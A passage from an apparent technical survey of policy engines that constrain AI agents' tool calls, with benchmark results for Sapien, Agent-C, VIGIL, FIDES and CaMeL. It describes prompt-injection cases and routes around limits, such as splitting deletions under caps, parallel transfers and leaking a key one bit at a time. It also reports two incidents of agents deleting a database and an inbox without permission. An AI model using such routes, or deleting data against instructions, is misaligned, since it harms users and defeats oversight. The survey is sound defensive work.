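Sapien compiles the expression into an automaton. Two runs can reach the same state with different results stored, so the engine tracks each possible state together with its stored values. Tiffany and colleagues illustrate this with a two-part task, forwarding an invoice from Acme to the accounting department and answering a question from Bob. Each part starts with a search of the inbox.

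| Call | What the engine considers possible afterwards |
|---|---|
| search for "Bob" | this was the search for the invoice, or the search for Bob's question |
| search for "Acme" | the invoice is in the first search and the question in the second, or the reverse |
| forward message 9 to accounting | only the reverse, because the Acme invoice is in the second search |
| reply to message 7 | both parts are complete, after a check of message 7 against the first search |

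The engine keeps both explanations of a search until a later call rules one out, so it doesn't have to determine the search's purpose right away. It denies a call only if no remaining explanation permits it. It then reports to the agent which argument failed which check, so that the agent can try something else.

Users don't always state the task in their request. If the user writes "do the tasks on my TODO list", the initial policy can allow only the call that fetches the list. Sapien leaves a gap in the policy after that call and has the model fill it once the list arrives. An attacker who can edit the list can influence this part of the policy. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the user has chosen to take instructions from the list, so an attacker with access to it could simply add a task.

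For questions that code can't answer, such as whether an email is a faithful summary of a document, a policy can use a language model to return a yes or no. If the model wrongly returns "yes", the policy's other restrictions still apply, so the email can go only to the address specified in the policy.

### How many attacks Sapien's policies rule out

Most security tests plant hostile text and count how often the agent obeys it, so the result depends on how well the model resists as well as on the policy. To measure only the policy, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controls the agent completely. For each pair of user task and attacker goal, they asked whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that reaches the goal.

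The researchers checked this in stages. If the policy forbids a tool the attack needs, the attack fails. If the policy permits the benchmark's own attack sequence, where there is one, the attack succeeds. In the remaining cases, they gave the policy and the goal to a hostile agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which searched for a permitted way to reach the goal. They decided by hand any cases that were still unresolved. They counted every yes-or-no question to a language model as answered in the attacker's favour, and assumed that a gap in the policy permits everything if the attacker can influence the text that fills it.

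Tiffany and colleagues used two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in simulated offices, chat channels, travel bookings and bank accounts, and yields 949 attack instances. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools. It has no attacks, so they wrote one or two for each task, 212 in total, which misuse the tools the task needs. For comparison, they had a model write each task a tool allowlist, which permits or forbids each tool for the whole task.

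| Benchmark and model | Ruled out by the allowlist | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

On AgentDojo, Sapien leaves open between a third and a half as many attacks as the allowlist does. The allowlist does well there because many of the attacks need a tool that the task doesn't. The attacks on Toolathlon don't need an extra tool, and the allowlist stops only a third of them. In a subset of 20 Toolathlon tasks that all four models ran, Sapien ruled out 62.5% to 85.0% of 40 attack instances, and the allowlist ruled out 22.5% to 35.0%.

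These figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from memory. The allowlists ignore arguments as well as history. A per-call rule that allows emails only to the address in the user's request would stop many of the same attacks without memory. Sapien's policies also get a second pass, in which the model corrects its draft, and the allowlists don't. The researchers didn't test policies with argument checks and the correction pass but no memory, which would have isolated the effect of memory.

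The worst-case method can overstate the risk, because a real hijacked agent may not find the one sequence that the policy permits, and a model asked about a suspicious email will sometimes answer no. It can also miss risks. A search that finds no attack doesn't prove that there is none, so "ruled out" depends partly on the researchers' own judgement.

More than 80% of the attacks that remain possible on each benchmark depend on meaning. In one Toolathlon task, the agent works out a walking route across a campus and saves it to a file, and the attacker wants the route to lead through dangerous construction zones. A policy can require the right file name but can't check whether the route is safe, even if it remembers earlier calls. On AgentDojo, 36% of the successful attack instances share a single goal, which is only to make the agent output a certain sentence. This takes no tool call, so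 a policy on tool calls can't prevent it.

Agents completed almost as many tasks with a policy as without one. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without any policy, and agents with an allowlist completed 0 to 2 fewer. In the 20-task subset of Toolathlon, agents completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy. The failures often came from wrong guesses about data that the policy's author couldn't see. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database had "London Luxury".

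The allowlist did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon, although it is the simpler restriction. It has to permit or forbid a sensitive tool for the whole task, and the model that writes it often forbids the tool. In one AgentDojo task, for example, the user asked the agent to carry out a list of tasks in an email. The allowlist blocked sending any email because the request didn't mention it, but one of the listed tasks needed a reply. Sapien allowed the agent to send email after it had read the list, and only to the sender of the list.

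### Agent-C's checks while the model writes a call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that intervenes while the model is still producing a call, whereas Sapien checks the finished call. The developer writes rules such as "before the agent opens an order, it must have identified the customer". The full version of this rule also requires that the identification succeeded and that the order belongs to that customer. The trace doesn't record who owns an order, so Agent-C looks this up in the shop's database.

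After the model writes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true. The solver looks for a continuation of the trace that satisfies every rule. If there is none, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can restart from the point where the model began to name the tool. Providers of commercial models don't give enough access for this, so Agent-C has to prompt those models again from the beginning. If the model hasn't produced a permissible call after a set number of attempts, it gets an error message.

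Kamath and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations with 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Model and tasks | Followed the policy: without / with Agent-C | Completed the task: without / with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% / 100% | 76.5% / 80.5% |
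| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% / 100% | 42.0% / 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% / 100% | 71.0% / 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% / 100% | 38.0% / 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% / 100% | 25.5% / 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% / 100% | 17.3% / 35.8% |

The design guarantees the 100%, since the test measures the same policy that the solver enforces. The result would be lower only if the rules misstated the policy or the software had a fault. The number of completed tasks is more informative. Every model completed more tasks with the guard, even though the guard rejects calls, and the weakest model in the table completed about twice as many. When the guard stops an agent from opening an order too early, the agent usually goes on to identify the customer and can then finish the task.

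The abstract gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate without Agent-C as 77.4%, which is lower than the table suggests for a typical task because it also counts 34 tasks in which a hostile user tries to get the agent to break the rules. Without Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in only 24% of the 17 hostile shop tasks and did what the attacker wanted in 29%, which fell to zero with Agent-C.

Kamath and colleagues also tested AgentSpec, another system of rules for agents, on the open-weight models. It raised Qwen3-32B's compliance on the shop tasks to 84%, and the model completed 37% of those tasks. On the airline tasks, the same model completed 38.7% with AgentSpec and 35.8% with Agent-C. They didn't run AgentSpec with the commercial models, so for those the table only compares using Agent-C with using no guard.

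To enforce rules about customer consent, Kamath and colleagues added a tool that only records the consent in the trace. The agent calls this tool itself, so it could record consent without having asked the customer.

### VIGIL and rules from written instructions

Developers increasingly give agents "skills", which are packages of scripts and instructions for a particular kind of work. The instructions often contain rules about order, such as stopping if a program's version is too old, but nothing enforces them. VIGIL, the system by Li and colleagues, uses a language model to translate these instructions into formal rules. Most of the rules fit one of six patterns. Three of them are banning something outright, requiring one step before another, and banning a step after a certain event until another event lifts the ban. A solver then checks the trace against the rules and identifies the call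 that broke one.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs that they had labelled by hand. The agent had broken a rule in 72 of them. They compared VIGIL with AgentSpec, with Progent, which compiles a policy into permissions for individual calls, and with a language model that judged the whole trace.

| System | Violations found, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
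| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Li and colleagues chose these runs because the instructions contained rules that a monitor could enforce, so the result probably overstates how well VIGIL performs. In the AgentDojo runs they tested, a single call usually reveals the violation, and the two systems performed nearly equally. VIGIL found 298 of about 300 violations with 35 false alarms, and AgentSpec found 290 with 41. We would expect this pattern if memory helps mainly with rules about sequences. It is better evidence for the value of remembering earlier calls than Sapien's comparison with an allowlist, although VIGIL and AgentSpec also differ in other ways.

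Remembering that a step happened is of limited use without its details. When Li and colleagues removed VIGIL's ability to tell which file or object a command referred to, the share of violations it found fell from 96% to 64%. VIGIL could still detect that a validation had taken place, but not what the agent had validated.

The researchers also tested VIGIL on 216 runs that used published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, with harmless stand-ins for the external programs. VIGIL raised 44 alarms, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them. In one run, the instructions told the agent to stop unless a Databricks program was at least version 0.292.0. The version check did not return a qualifying version, but the agent tried to deploy anyway.

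VIGIL's mistakes have two main sources. First, the translation can lose a detail. In one case, a rule about changing calendar entries in bulk became a rule about changing any entry, so VIGIL flagged a single rescheduled meeting. Second, VIGIL can't check actions that the trace doesn't record. In one run, the policy required an integrity check between archiving a file and deleting the original. The agent called a script named `secure_archive.py`, which created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original, but the trace recorded only a single call.

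## Many small actions: counting and summing

In example B, the agent stays within its cap of 100 records per call but still deletes 50,000, because nothing limits the number of calls. To limit deletions overall, the policy engine has to keep a running total across calls.

### Counts, sums and distinct counts

Suppose the agent's deletion calls arrive at times $t_1, \dots, t_n$, and the engine is now judging the last one. Call $i$ asks to delete $a_i$ records belonging to customer $x_i$. For a time window of length $w$, the engine can compute

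$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{count} &= \big|\{\,i : t_n - t_i < w\,\}\big| \\
\text{sum} &= \sum_{i\,:\,t_n - t_i < w} a_i \\
\text{distinct count} &= \big|\{\,x_i : t_n - t_i < w\,\}\big|
\end{aligned}
$$

and deny the call if the result is over a limit. All three include the current call. As time passes, old calls drop out of the window and the numbers can fall again.

| Calls within the window | Count | Sum of records | Distinct customers |
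|---|---|---|---|
| 500 calls, each deleting one record of the same customer | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| 500 calls, each deleting 100 records of a different customer | 500 | 50,000 | 500 |
| one call that deletes 50,000 records of one customer | 1 | 50,000 | 1 |

The count is the same in the first and second cases, although the second destroys a hundred times as much data, and the third case barely raises it. A per-call cap would stop the third, so a count limit and a per-call cap are more useful together. One of AWS's examples allows three transfers in five minutes and denies the fourth. The same rule, applied to deletions of up to 100 records each, would allow at most 300 records to be deleted in any five minutes. But it would also deny a fourth deletion when each call removes a single record.

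A distinct count suits harm that grows with the number of people affected, such as an agent that sends the wrong invoice to one customer after another. It also matters for approvals. AWS warns that a rule requiring at least two earlier events doesn't check that they came from different callers, so one person could approve twice. InfoQ lists ready-made Dogwood operators for the count, the sum and the distinct count, while AWS's documentation for its own product lists only the first two.

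### A withdrawal limit in temporal logic

Banks faced this problem before AI agents did. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, added sums, counts and averages to temporal logic so that a monitor could check rules against fraud. Their first example is that a user may not withdraw more than $10,000 from a credit card account within 31 days:

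$$\Box\,\forall u.\,\forall s.\;\big[\mathrm{SUM}_a\,a.\;\Diamond^{-}_{[0,31)}\,\mathrm{withdraw}(u,a)\big](s;u)\;\Rightarrow\; s \le 10000$$

The diamond means "at some earlier point", as before, and the interval below it restricts the search to the last 31 days. For each user $u$, the operator SUM adds up the withdrawn amounts $a$ to give the total $s$. The box requires $s$ to stay within the limit at every moment.

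Read literally, this formula can give too low a total, because the logic collects withdrawals in a set, and a set holds each element only once. In an example from Basin and colleagues, Bob withdraws 9 and 3 on day 5 and another 3 on day 8. The formula gives 12 instead of 15 because the two withdrawals of 3 look the same. Attaching the time to each withdrawal makes the two distinct. If two withdrawals can happen at the same time, each also needs a serial number.

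Summing an agent's actions over a set would be a serious mistake. The 500 deletion calls in example B can be identical in every field, in which case the set would keep only one of them and the total would stay at 100 records however many calls the agent made.

The window also determines what the rule can miss. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, run a 30-day version of the rule on a short log. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, which breaks the rule. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60. His total is $11,000, but no 30-day window contains both, so the monitor does not report him. Under the 31-day rule, a customer could take out $10,000 every 31 days, or $120,000 in a year.

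### The same rule for an agent's transfers

AWS gives a Dogwood rule of the same kind, which denies a transfer that brings the total of the last five minutes to 3,000. Here it is with the gateway's address shortened and comments added:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"FundsTarget___transfer_funds",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"...my-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  exists (total: Long).
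    // add up the amounts, keeping the moment t of each one
    (sum amt for (amt: Long), (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 5m (
        // of all transfers requested through this gateway
        AgentCore::Action::"FundsTarget___transfer_funds"::request{
          eventResource: resource, input.amount: amt
        } && tp(t)))) == total
    // the rule applies once the total has reached 3,000
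    && total >= 3000
};
```

The term `tp(t)` ties each amount to its own point in the history, so two transfers of the same amount both count. If an agent attempts three transfers of 1,000 within five minutes, the engine allows the first two and denies the third, which would bring the total to exactly 3,000. An administrator who wants to permit a total of 3,000 has to write `>` instead of `>=`.

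AWS's documents are inconsistent about whether a denied transfer counts toward the limit. According to the event list in AWS's guide, a denied call produces an `error` event but no `request` event. But AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes `request` events as everything the agent attempted, and states that a denied attempt still counts.

Suppose the agent requests a transfer of 1,000 at minutes 0, 1 and 2. The engine denies the third request, and the agent retries every minute. If denied requests don't count towards the total, the earlier transfers drop out of the window and a retry succeeds by minute 6. If they do count, each retry adds another 1,000, and the agent stays blocked for as long as it keeps trying. Both behaviours are defensible, but an administrator needs to know which one the engine has, and a short test would show this.

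The rule also has to specify which transfers it adds up. "No more than three refunds per hour" could mean three by this agent or three to the same account. One of AWS's examples allows three refund attempts per hour for the same account. That stops an agent from refunding one customer repeatedly, but the agent could still issue three refunds to each of 1,000 customers within the hour. An administrator who wants to prevent both needs two rules. Each counter in AWS's product also covers only one session, so a new session starts from zero.

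### Three transfers at the same moment

The rule above adds up requested transfers rather than completed ones. InfoQ, reporting on AWS's announcement of Dogwood, gives an example in which the cap is $5,000 and an agent sends three $2,000 transfers in parallel, so all three reach the engine before any has completed. A rule that counted only completed transfers would allow all three, for a total of $6,000.

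| Transfer | Total if the rule sums responses | Verdict | Total if the rule sums requests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first $2,000 | $0 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| second $2,000 | $0 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| third $2,000 | $0 | allow | $6,000 | deny |

With responses, $6,000 leaves the account despite the cap. The overshoot grows with the number of calls the agent sends at once, so the same rule would let $100,000 through with 50 parallel transfers.

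A rule that sums responses can fail even when the agent makes one transfer at a time. When the third request arrives, the completed transfers total $4,000, which is under the cap, so the engine allows a transfer that raises the total past the cap to $6,000. The rule can avoid this by adding the proposed amount to the sum before comparing it with the cap. That doesn't help with parallel calls, because the rule would still calculate a total of only $2,000 for each one.

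Summing requests works only if the engine records each request before it checks the next. If it checked two requests at once against the same history, it would again miss their combined effect.

The drawback of summing requests is that a transfer counts even if it later fails. If the payment service is down and the agent tries three times, it may use up its limit without moving any money. For a spending cap, overcounting is usually better than undercounting, though this isn't so for a rule that requires an earlier login.

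### When the size of a deletion is not known in advance

A deletion request often doesn't specify how many records it will remove, whereas a transfer request includes the amount. If an agent asks a database to remove "all orders older than two years", the number of records depends on what the database contains, and the tool can report it only afterwards, in the `response` event.

A rule about the number of records deleted can therefore run into the concurrency problem again. If it adds up the numbers in the responses, the total leaves out deletions still in progress, as well as the one being checked. The first request might match 50,000 records, but the total would still be zero when the rule is applied to it.

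The most reliable fix is to change the tool so that every deletion call must include a maximum number of records, which the tool enforces. The engine can then read the maximum from each request and add them up. Some calls will delete fewer records than their maximum, so the sum overstates the damage, but the real total can't exceed it.

If the administrator can't change the tool, the rule could require the agent to count the records that match the filter first, and allow the deletion only if that count is recent and below some limit. This is weaker, because the data may change between the count and the deletion. Alternatively, the rule could allow only calls that list records by their ID numbers. The length of the list then shows how many records the call names, though deleting a customer may also delete that customer's orders if the database's designer linked them that way.

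The sum also has to cover every tool that can do the same damage. A limit on `delete_records` doesn't cap how much data an agent can delete if it can also drop a whole table or run its own database commands.

Counting an agent's actions can miss harm done by a single large one. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, posted on X that a coding agent from Replit had wiped his production database during a code freeze. The database held records of about 1,200 executives. According to the agent's own explanation, which Lemkin posted, it had run a destructive database command without permission. A counter would have recorded only one action. A per-call rule against destructive commands on production data could have stopped it without any record of earlier actions.

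The second incident looks more like example B. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, posted that her OpenClaw agent, an open-source personal assistant, was deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. She believed that it had lost her instruction when it condensed its earlier conversation to make room for a large inbox. The agent worked through the inbox in a series of steps, so a limit on total deletions could have halted it partway. If a policy engine enforces that limit, it doesn't depend on what remains in the model's context.

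### How to set the limit

A limit on actions in a short window can still allow a large daily total. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a cap of 100 deletions per five minutes permits 28,800 a day. If amounts are whole numbers, AWS's transfer rule permits up to 2,999 every five minutes, or 863,712 a day.

A longer window lowers the total but hinders legitimate bulk work. The table compares three limits, assuming the agent always deletes as much as the limit allows. The last column applies equally to an agent that has gone wrong and to an administrator closing down an old product.

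| Limit | Most deletions in a day | Time until 50,000 records are gone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per five minutes | 28,800 | about 42 hours |
| 1,000 per hour | 24,000 | 49 hours |
| 1,000 per 24 hours | 1,000 | 49 days |

Without any limit, an agent that makes one call per second, with 100 records in each, finishes in under nine minutes. The first limit stretches this to almost two days, which helps if someone checks the logs daily but hardly at all over a long weekend. The third limit keeps the loss small, but a clear-out that should take an afternoon would take seven weeks.

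An administrator can combine a short and a long window, for instance by limiting deletions to 100 per five minutes and 1,000 per day. Both limits are `forbid` rules, so adding the second can only make the policy stricter. The short window catches a sudden burst early, and the long one limits deletions made at a slower pace.

AWS's product can't directly enforce the 31-day withdrawal rule because its windows last at most 24 hours. A daily limit could be used instead, but it would have to be about $322 to guarantee that a customer withdraws no more than $10,000 in 31 days. That would block a customer who withdraws $400 once a month.

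Windows in Dogwood slide, so they are always measured back from the current call. Many business rules reset at a fixed time, such as midnight. With a midnight reset, an agent limited to 1,000 deletions a day could make 1,000 at 11:55 p.m. and another 1,000 at 12:05 a.m. A sliding 24-hour window prevents this, but it is harder to explain to a user why their next deletion becomes possible at 4:17 p.m. AWS advises customers who need a fixed reset to use a different control, and InfoQ lists windows with fixed resets among the planned additions to the language.

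No single limit suits both ordinary days and the day of a planned clear-out. Basin and colleagues formalise other fraud rules that suggest two solutions. In one, each user sets a personal limit, and the monitor applies the most recent one. Similarly, a person could raise an agent's deletion limit to 50,000 for the afternoon of the clear-out, provided that the agent can't call the tool that raises it.

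Another rule limits a user's largest withdrawal of the last week to twice their average over the last 91 days. A similar limit on deletions would adapt to a team that often deletes a lot, but it would miss the 500 calls in example B because each is of the usual size. To catch them, a rule would have to compare totals, such as today's deletions with the daily average. It would also need months of history, and an agent that deleted slightly more each week would gradually raise its own limit.

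### What bank reporting law adds

US law on cash reporting combines a rule for adding up transactions with a rule about intent. Banks must report large cash transactions. Under eCFR's *Aggregation*, a section of the online edition of federal regulations, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and that they total more than $10,000 in cash in, or in cash out, during one business day. All of its domestic branches count as the same bank. If the bank knows that a customer deposited $6,000 in cash at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, it must report the two as a single deposit of $11,000.

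This is a sum over an argument, grouped by person, that resets each business day. A deposit that goes over the limit leads to a report but may still go through, unlike a call that exceeds a policy engine's limit. A threshold that only triggers a report can be much lower than one that blocks, because a false alarm means someone fills out a form rather than losing a day's work. A policy engine could likewise alert a person at 1,000 deletions and deny calls only at 10,000.

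A sum over a fixed period can miss amounts split across periods. Someone who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday stays below $10,000 on both days. Congress therefore created a separate offence. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the offender also breaks another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

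The offence has no minimum amount and no time window, so splitting the money into smaller deposits or waiting longer between them doesn't make it legal. It covers failed attempts, as well as transactions spread over several banks, none of which sees the total. It doesn't cover people whose deposits only look suspicious. A shop that deposits $9,000 in cash takings every evening has done nothing wrong, but its record looks the same as that of someone splitting up a larger sum. A counter has to treat the two alike, so a limit low enough to stop the person splitting the money also stops the shop.

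But proving intent requires evidence from outside the sequence, such as messages or testimony, and a court has months to weigh it. A policy engine has to decide whether to allow a call before it runs, usually from the trace alone. The law also works partly by deterrence, and there is no obvious equivalent for an agent that has misread a date filter and isn't trying to evade anything.

A trace can contain hints of evasion, such as an agent sending five deletions of 100 records after the engine denies a deletion of 500. Splitting a job to get under a cap would look bad in a person's bank records, but it is weak evidence against an agent. A helpful error message gives the limit as 100 records per call, and the natural way to comply is to split the job into hundreds. An administrator who sets a per-call cap without limiting the total has, in effect, told the agent to do this.

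## Following data from one call to the next

The two-state rule for example A blocks harmless posts along with the leak of the API key, because the engine records only that the agent has read a secret, not where the text of a later post came from. To tell harmless posts from harmful ones, the engine has to follow the data from one call to the next.

Computer scientists call this information-flow control, and Dorothy Denning published its standard model in 1976. A tracker attaches a label to data when a source call brings it in, carries the label along as the program uses the data, and checks the label when a sink call would send the data out. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft adapted the method to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

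### Labels and how they combine

Two kinds of label matter for agents. A secrecy label specifies who may read the data, and a trust label specifies who could have written it. In the simplest version, data is labeled secret or public, and trusted or untrusted. Costa and colleagues also describe a version where each label is a list of people.

Suppose only Ann and Ben may read the configuration file, while the whole team may read the build log. Only Ann and Ben may then read a message that draws on both. With trust, the lists grow instead of shrinking, because anyone who could have written either text could have influenced the message. If $R$ is the set of permitted readers, $W$ the set of possible writers, and $z$ combines $x$ and $y$, then

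$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y), \qquad W(z) = W(x) \cup W(y).$$

In both cases the result takes the stricter label.

The engine can make two checks at the sink. A post passes the secrecy check if everyone who can read the channel is also allowed to read the data in the post. If Carl is in the channel but isn't allowed to read the configuration file, the engine denies any post that draws on that file. The trust check applies to calls with consequences, such as payments. The engine denies such a call if somebody untrusted could have influenced it.

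The secrecy check doesn't stop prompt injection. An attacker's text can still make the agent post data to a channel, but only data that the channel's members are already allowed to read. Used alone, the trust check lets an agent reveal a secret as long as only trusted text has influenced the agent. Costa and colleagues suggest treating such a disclosure as intentional, but a model can also paste a key into a message by mistake.

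### Why labels spread so far in a language model

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow data through each instruction. If the program adds two numbers, the total depends on those two numbers and not on a password elsewhere in memory. But a language model computes its output from everything in its context, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and all earlier results. Nobody can reliably tell from the outside which parts affected the output.

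A cautious tracker therefore gives every output the strictest combination of all the labels in the context. Once the agent has read the key, all its later messages and arguments count as secret, even a post that only reports a failed build. Combining labels never makes them less strict, so in a long session almost everything tends to end up marked secret and untrusted.

This tracker has nearly the same fault as the two-state rule, because it blocks every post to the team's shared channel after the read. Unlike that rule, it still allows a post to a channel that only Ann and Ben can read.

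One way to be more precise is to find out which messages influenced an output and have the model rewrite it with only those messages in its context. Costa and colleagues cite work by Siddiqui and colleagues that does this, with answers of similar quality. The new output can't contain a secret that the model didn't have while rewriting. Another way is to keep the secret out of the context from the start.

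### Five calls under coarse and fine labels

Suppose the configuration file in example A contains the API key and a timeout, which is how long the software waits for the payment service to answer. The user asks the agent to find out why the build fails and why payments time out. A coarse tracker keeps one label for the whole context, while a fine tracker labels each field of the file separately and shows the model a placeholder instead of the key. "Public" in the table means everyone in the channel may read the data.

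| Call | Coarse tracking | Fine tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. read the configuration file | allow; the context becomes secret | allow; the context stays public |
| 2. read the build log | allow; the context stays secret | allow; the context stays public |
| 3. post "the build lacks a module" | deny | allow |
| 4. post "the timeout is too short" | deny | allow |
| 5. post the key | deny | deny |

The two trackers differ on calls 3 and 4, which coarse tracking wrongly blocks. In call 5, the agent can put only the placeholder in its message. Before the call runs, the engine replaces the placeholder with the key, checks the key's label, and denies the post.

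Fine tracking works here because the agent can do the task without seeing the key. If the user asks why the payment service rejects the key, the model may have to read it. The context then becomes secret, and the two trackers give the same verdicts from that point on. Fine tracking also requires someone to mark the key as secret and the timeout as public, which is easy in a file with named fields but not if an engineer has pasted the key into a comment.

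### How FIDES hides data from the model

FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, uses placeholders of this kind. It works in the planner, the part of the agent's software that decides what goes into the model's context and passes on the calls the model requests.

1. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the context.
2. If a field's label is stricter, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
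3. The model can use that name as an argument. FIDES puts the stored value in its place before the call runs, and the value keeps its label.
4. The policy engine checks the labels of the call and its arguments.
5. If somebody has to read the hidden text, the planner can send it to a second model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, a chat service. FIDES hides the emails from the first model, the second model summarises them, and the first model sends the summary without reading it. Whether a message is sent, and to whom, then depends only on the user's request. A hostile email can still spoil the summary, for example with an instruction to the second model to leave it empty, but it can't change who receives the message.

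Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| coarse labels, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged equally across the four columns, task completion fell from 84% to 42% with coarse labels and was 50% with FIDES. FIDES did worse than coarse labels on the travel tasks. The rules allowed many travel tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding the text helped little, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over coarse labels grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

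A better model doesn't help with tasks that the labels rule out. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the engine denies the payment. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended, but a user who wanted to pay a bill would call them false blocks.

Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the planner. With the checks on, none succeeded against the coarse planner or FIDES, after the researchers reviewed the benchmark's verdicts by hand and removed cases such as attacks that the engine had blocked. With its checks off, FIDES let 21 attacks through, so the guarantee comes from the check at the sink, not from hiding the data.

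The zero is partly due to the choice of labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. An administrator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and an attack through a field labeled "trusted" would pass the trust check.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) fixes more of the agent's behaviour in advance. According to *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026), CaMeL derives the order of the steps and the permitted flow of data from the user's request. Data that the agent reads later can't change the steps. CaMeL also restricts where data may go, using permissions called capabilities.

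*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) groups CaMeL with FIDES because both use the "Dual LLM" pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and requests tool calls without reading untrusted data, and a second model, which can't use tools, reads that data.

For the request "find Acme's latest invoice and pay it", a system of this kind fixes the steps before it opens any invoice: search for the invoice, extract the amount and pay Acme. If the invoice contains an instruction to forward the user's emails, the plan has no step for doing so. A false amount on the invoice can still cause a wrong payment, because the plan takes the amount from the invoice.

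A fixed plan can include a branch, such as "if an email asks for a meeting, create a calendar entry", but not a step that only a document specifies. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, the right steps depend on the list. Sapien avoids this limit by completing its policy after the list arrives.

The separation can also make agents much less useful if the planning model gets too little information. Costa and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which the planner hid all untrusted data and had no second model to read it. No real attack succeeded even without policy checks, but the agents completed only 38% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the type of task. CaMeL's second model is meant to avoid much of this loss.

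### Who may lower a label

If labels could only get stricter, an agent could never publish anything it learned from confidential material, even if the information was harmless. Any practical system therefore needs someone or something that can lower a label. This means deciding that a piece of secret data may go to more people, or that a piece of untrusted data is safe to act on.

An administrator can decide in advance which data may be released, for instance by marking the timeout as public. A person can approve a particular message when the agent tries to send it. A program can also clear a text for release, for instance by removing keys from it.

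FIDES can lower labels according to how much information an answer can contain. Suppose the agent must check whether any new email asks for a meeting. The second model reads the emails, and the software restricts its answer to "yes" or "no". A one-bit answer is too short to contain a new instruction, so a policy may let the planner see it and continue. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo test, so the results above don't show how well they work.

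An attacker who controls a single bit can still do damage if that bit decides something important, such as whether a manager has approved a payment. An agent that can ask unlimited yes-or-no questions about a secret can also learn it one bit at a time, so a 120-bit key takes only 120 questions. A policy that lets the agent see such answers therefore also needs a counter to limit how many it gets.

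A mistake in lowering a label is hard to catch because every later check relies on the new label. If a program that removes keys from messages misses one, the engine treats the message as public and allows the post. Chinaei argues that whatever lowers a label must be outside the language model and hard to manipulate. He suggests a permission that covers one specific value or transformation and leaves a record for auditors, but he considers the problem open.

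False blocks make this worse. An administrator whose agents keep failing on harmless tasks has a reason to lower labels broadly, and each broad exception makes the tracker less useful.

### PCAS and its graph of causes

FIDES and CaMeL change how the agent plans, whereas the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) leaves planning alone and checks the agent's actions from the outside. The system was first called PCAS (Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems) and is called FORGE in the current version of the paper.

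PCAS records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, and draws an arrow from each event to the later events that may depend on it. When an agent proposes a call, PCAS holds the call and follows the arrows backwards to collect every event that could have influenced it. PCAS then evaluates the rules and either runs the call or returns a denial with an explanation.

Administrators write the rules in Datalog, a language of if-then statements about facts. A policy for example A might look like this, with simplified names:

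```
// the result of reading the key file is secret
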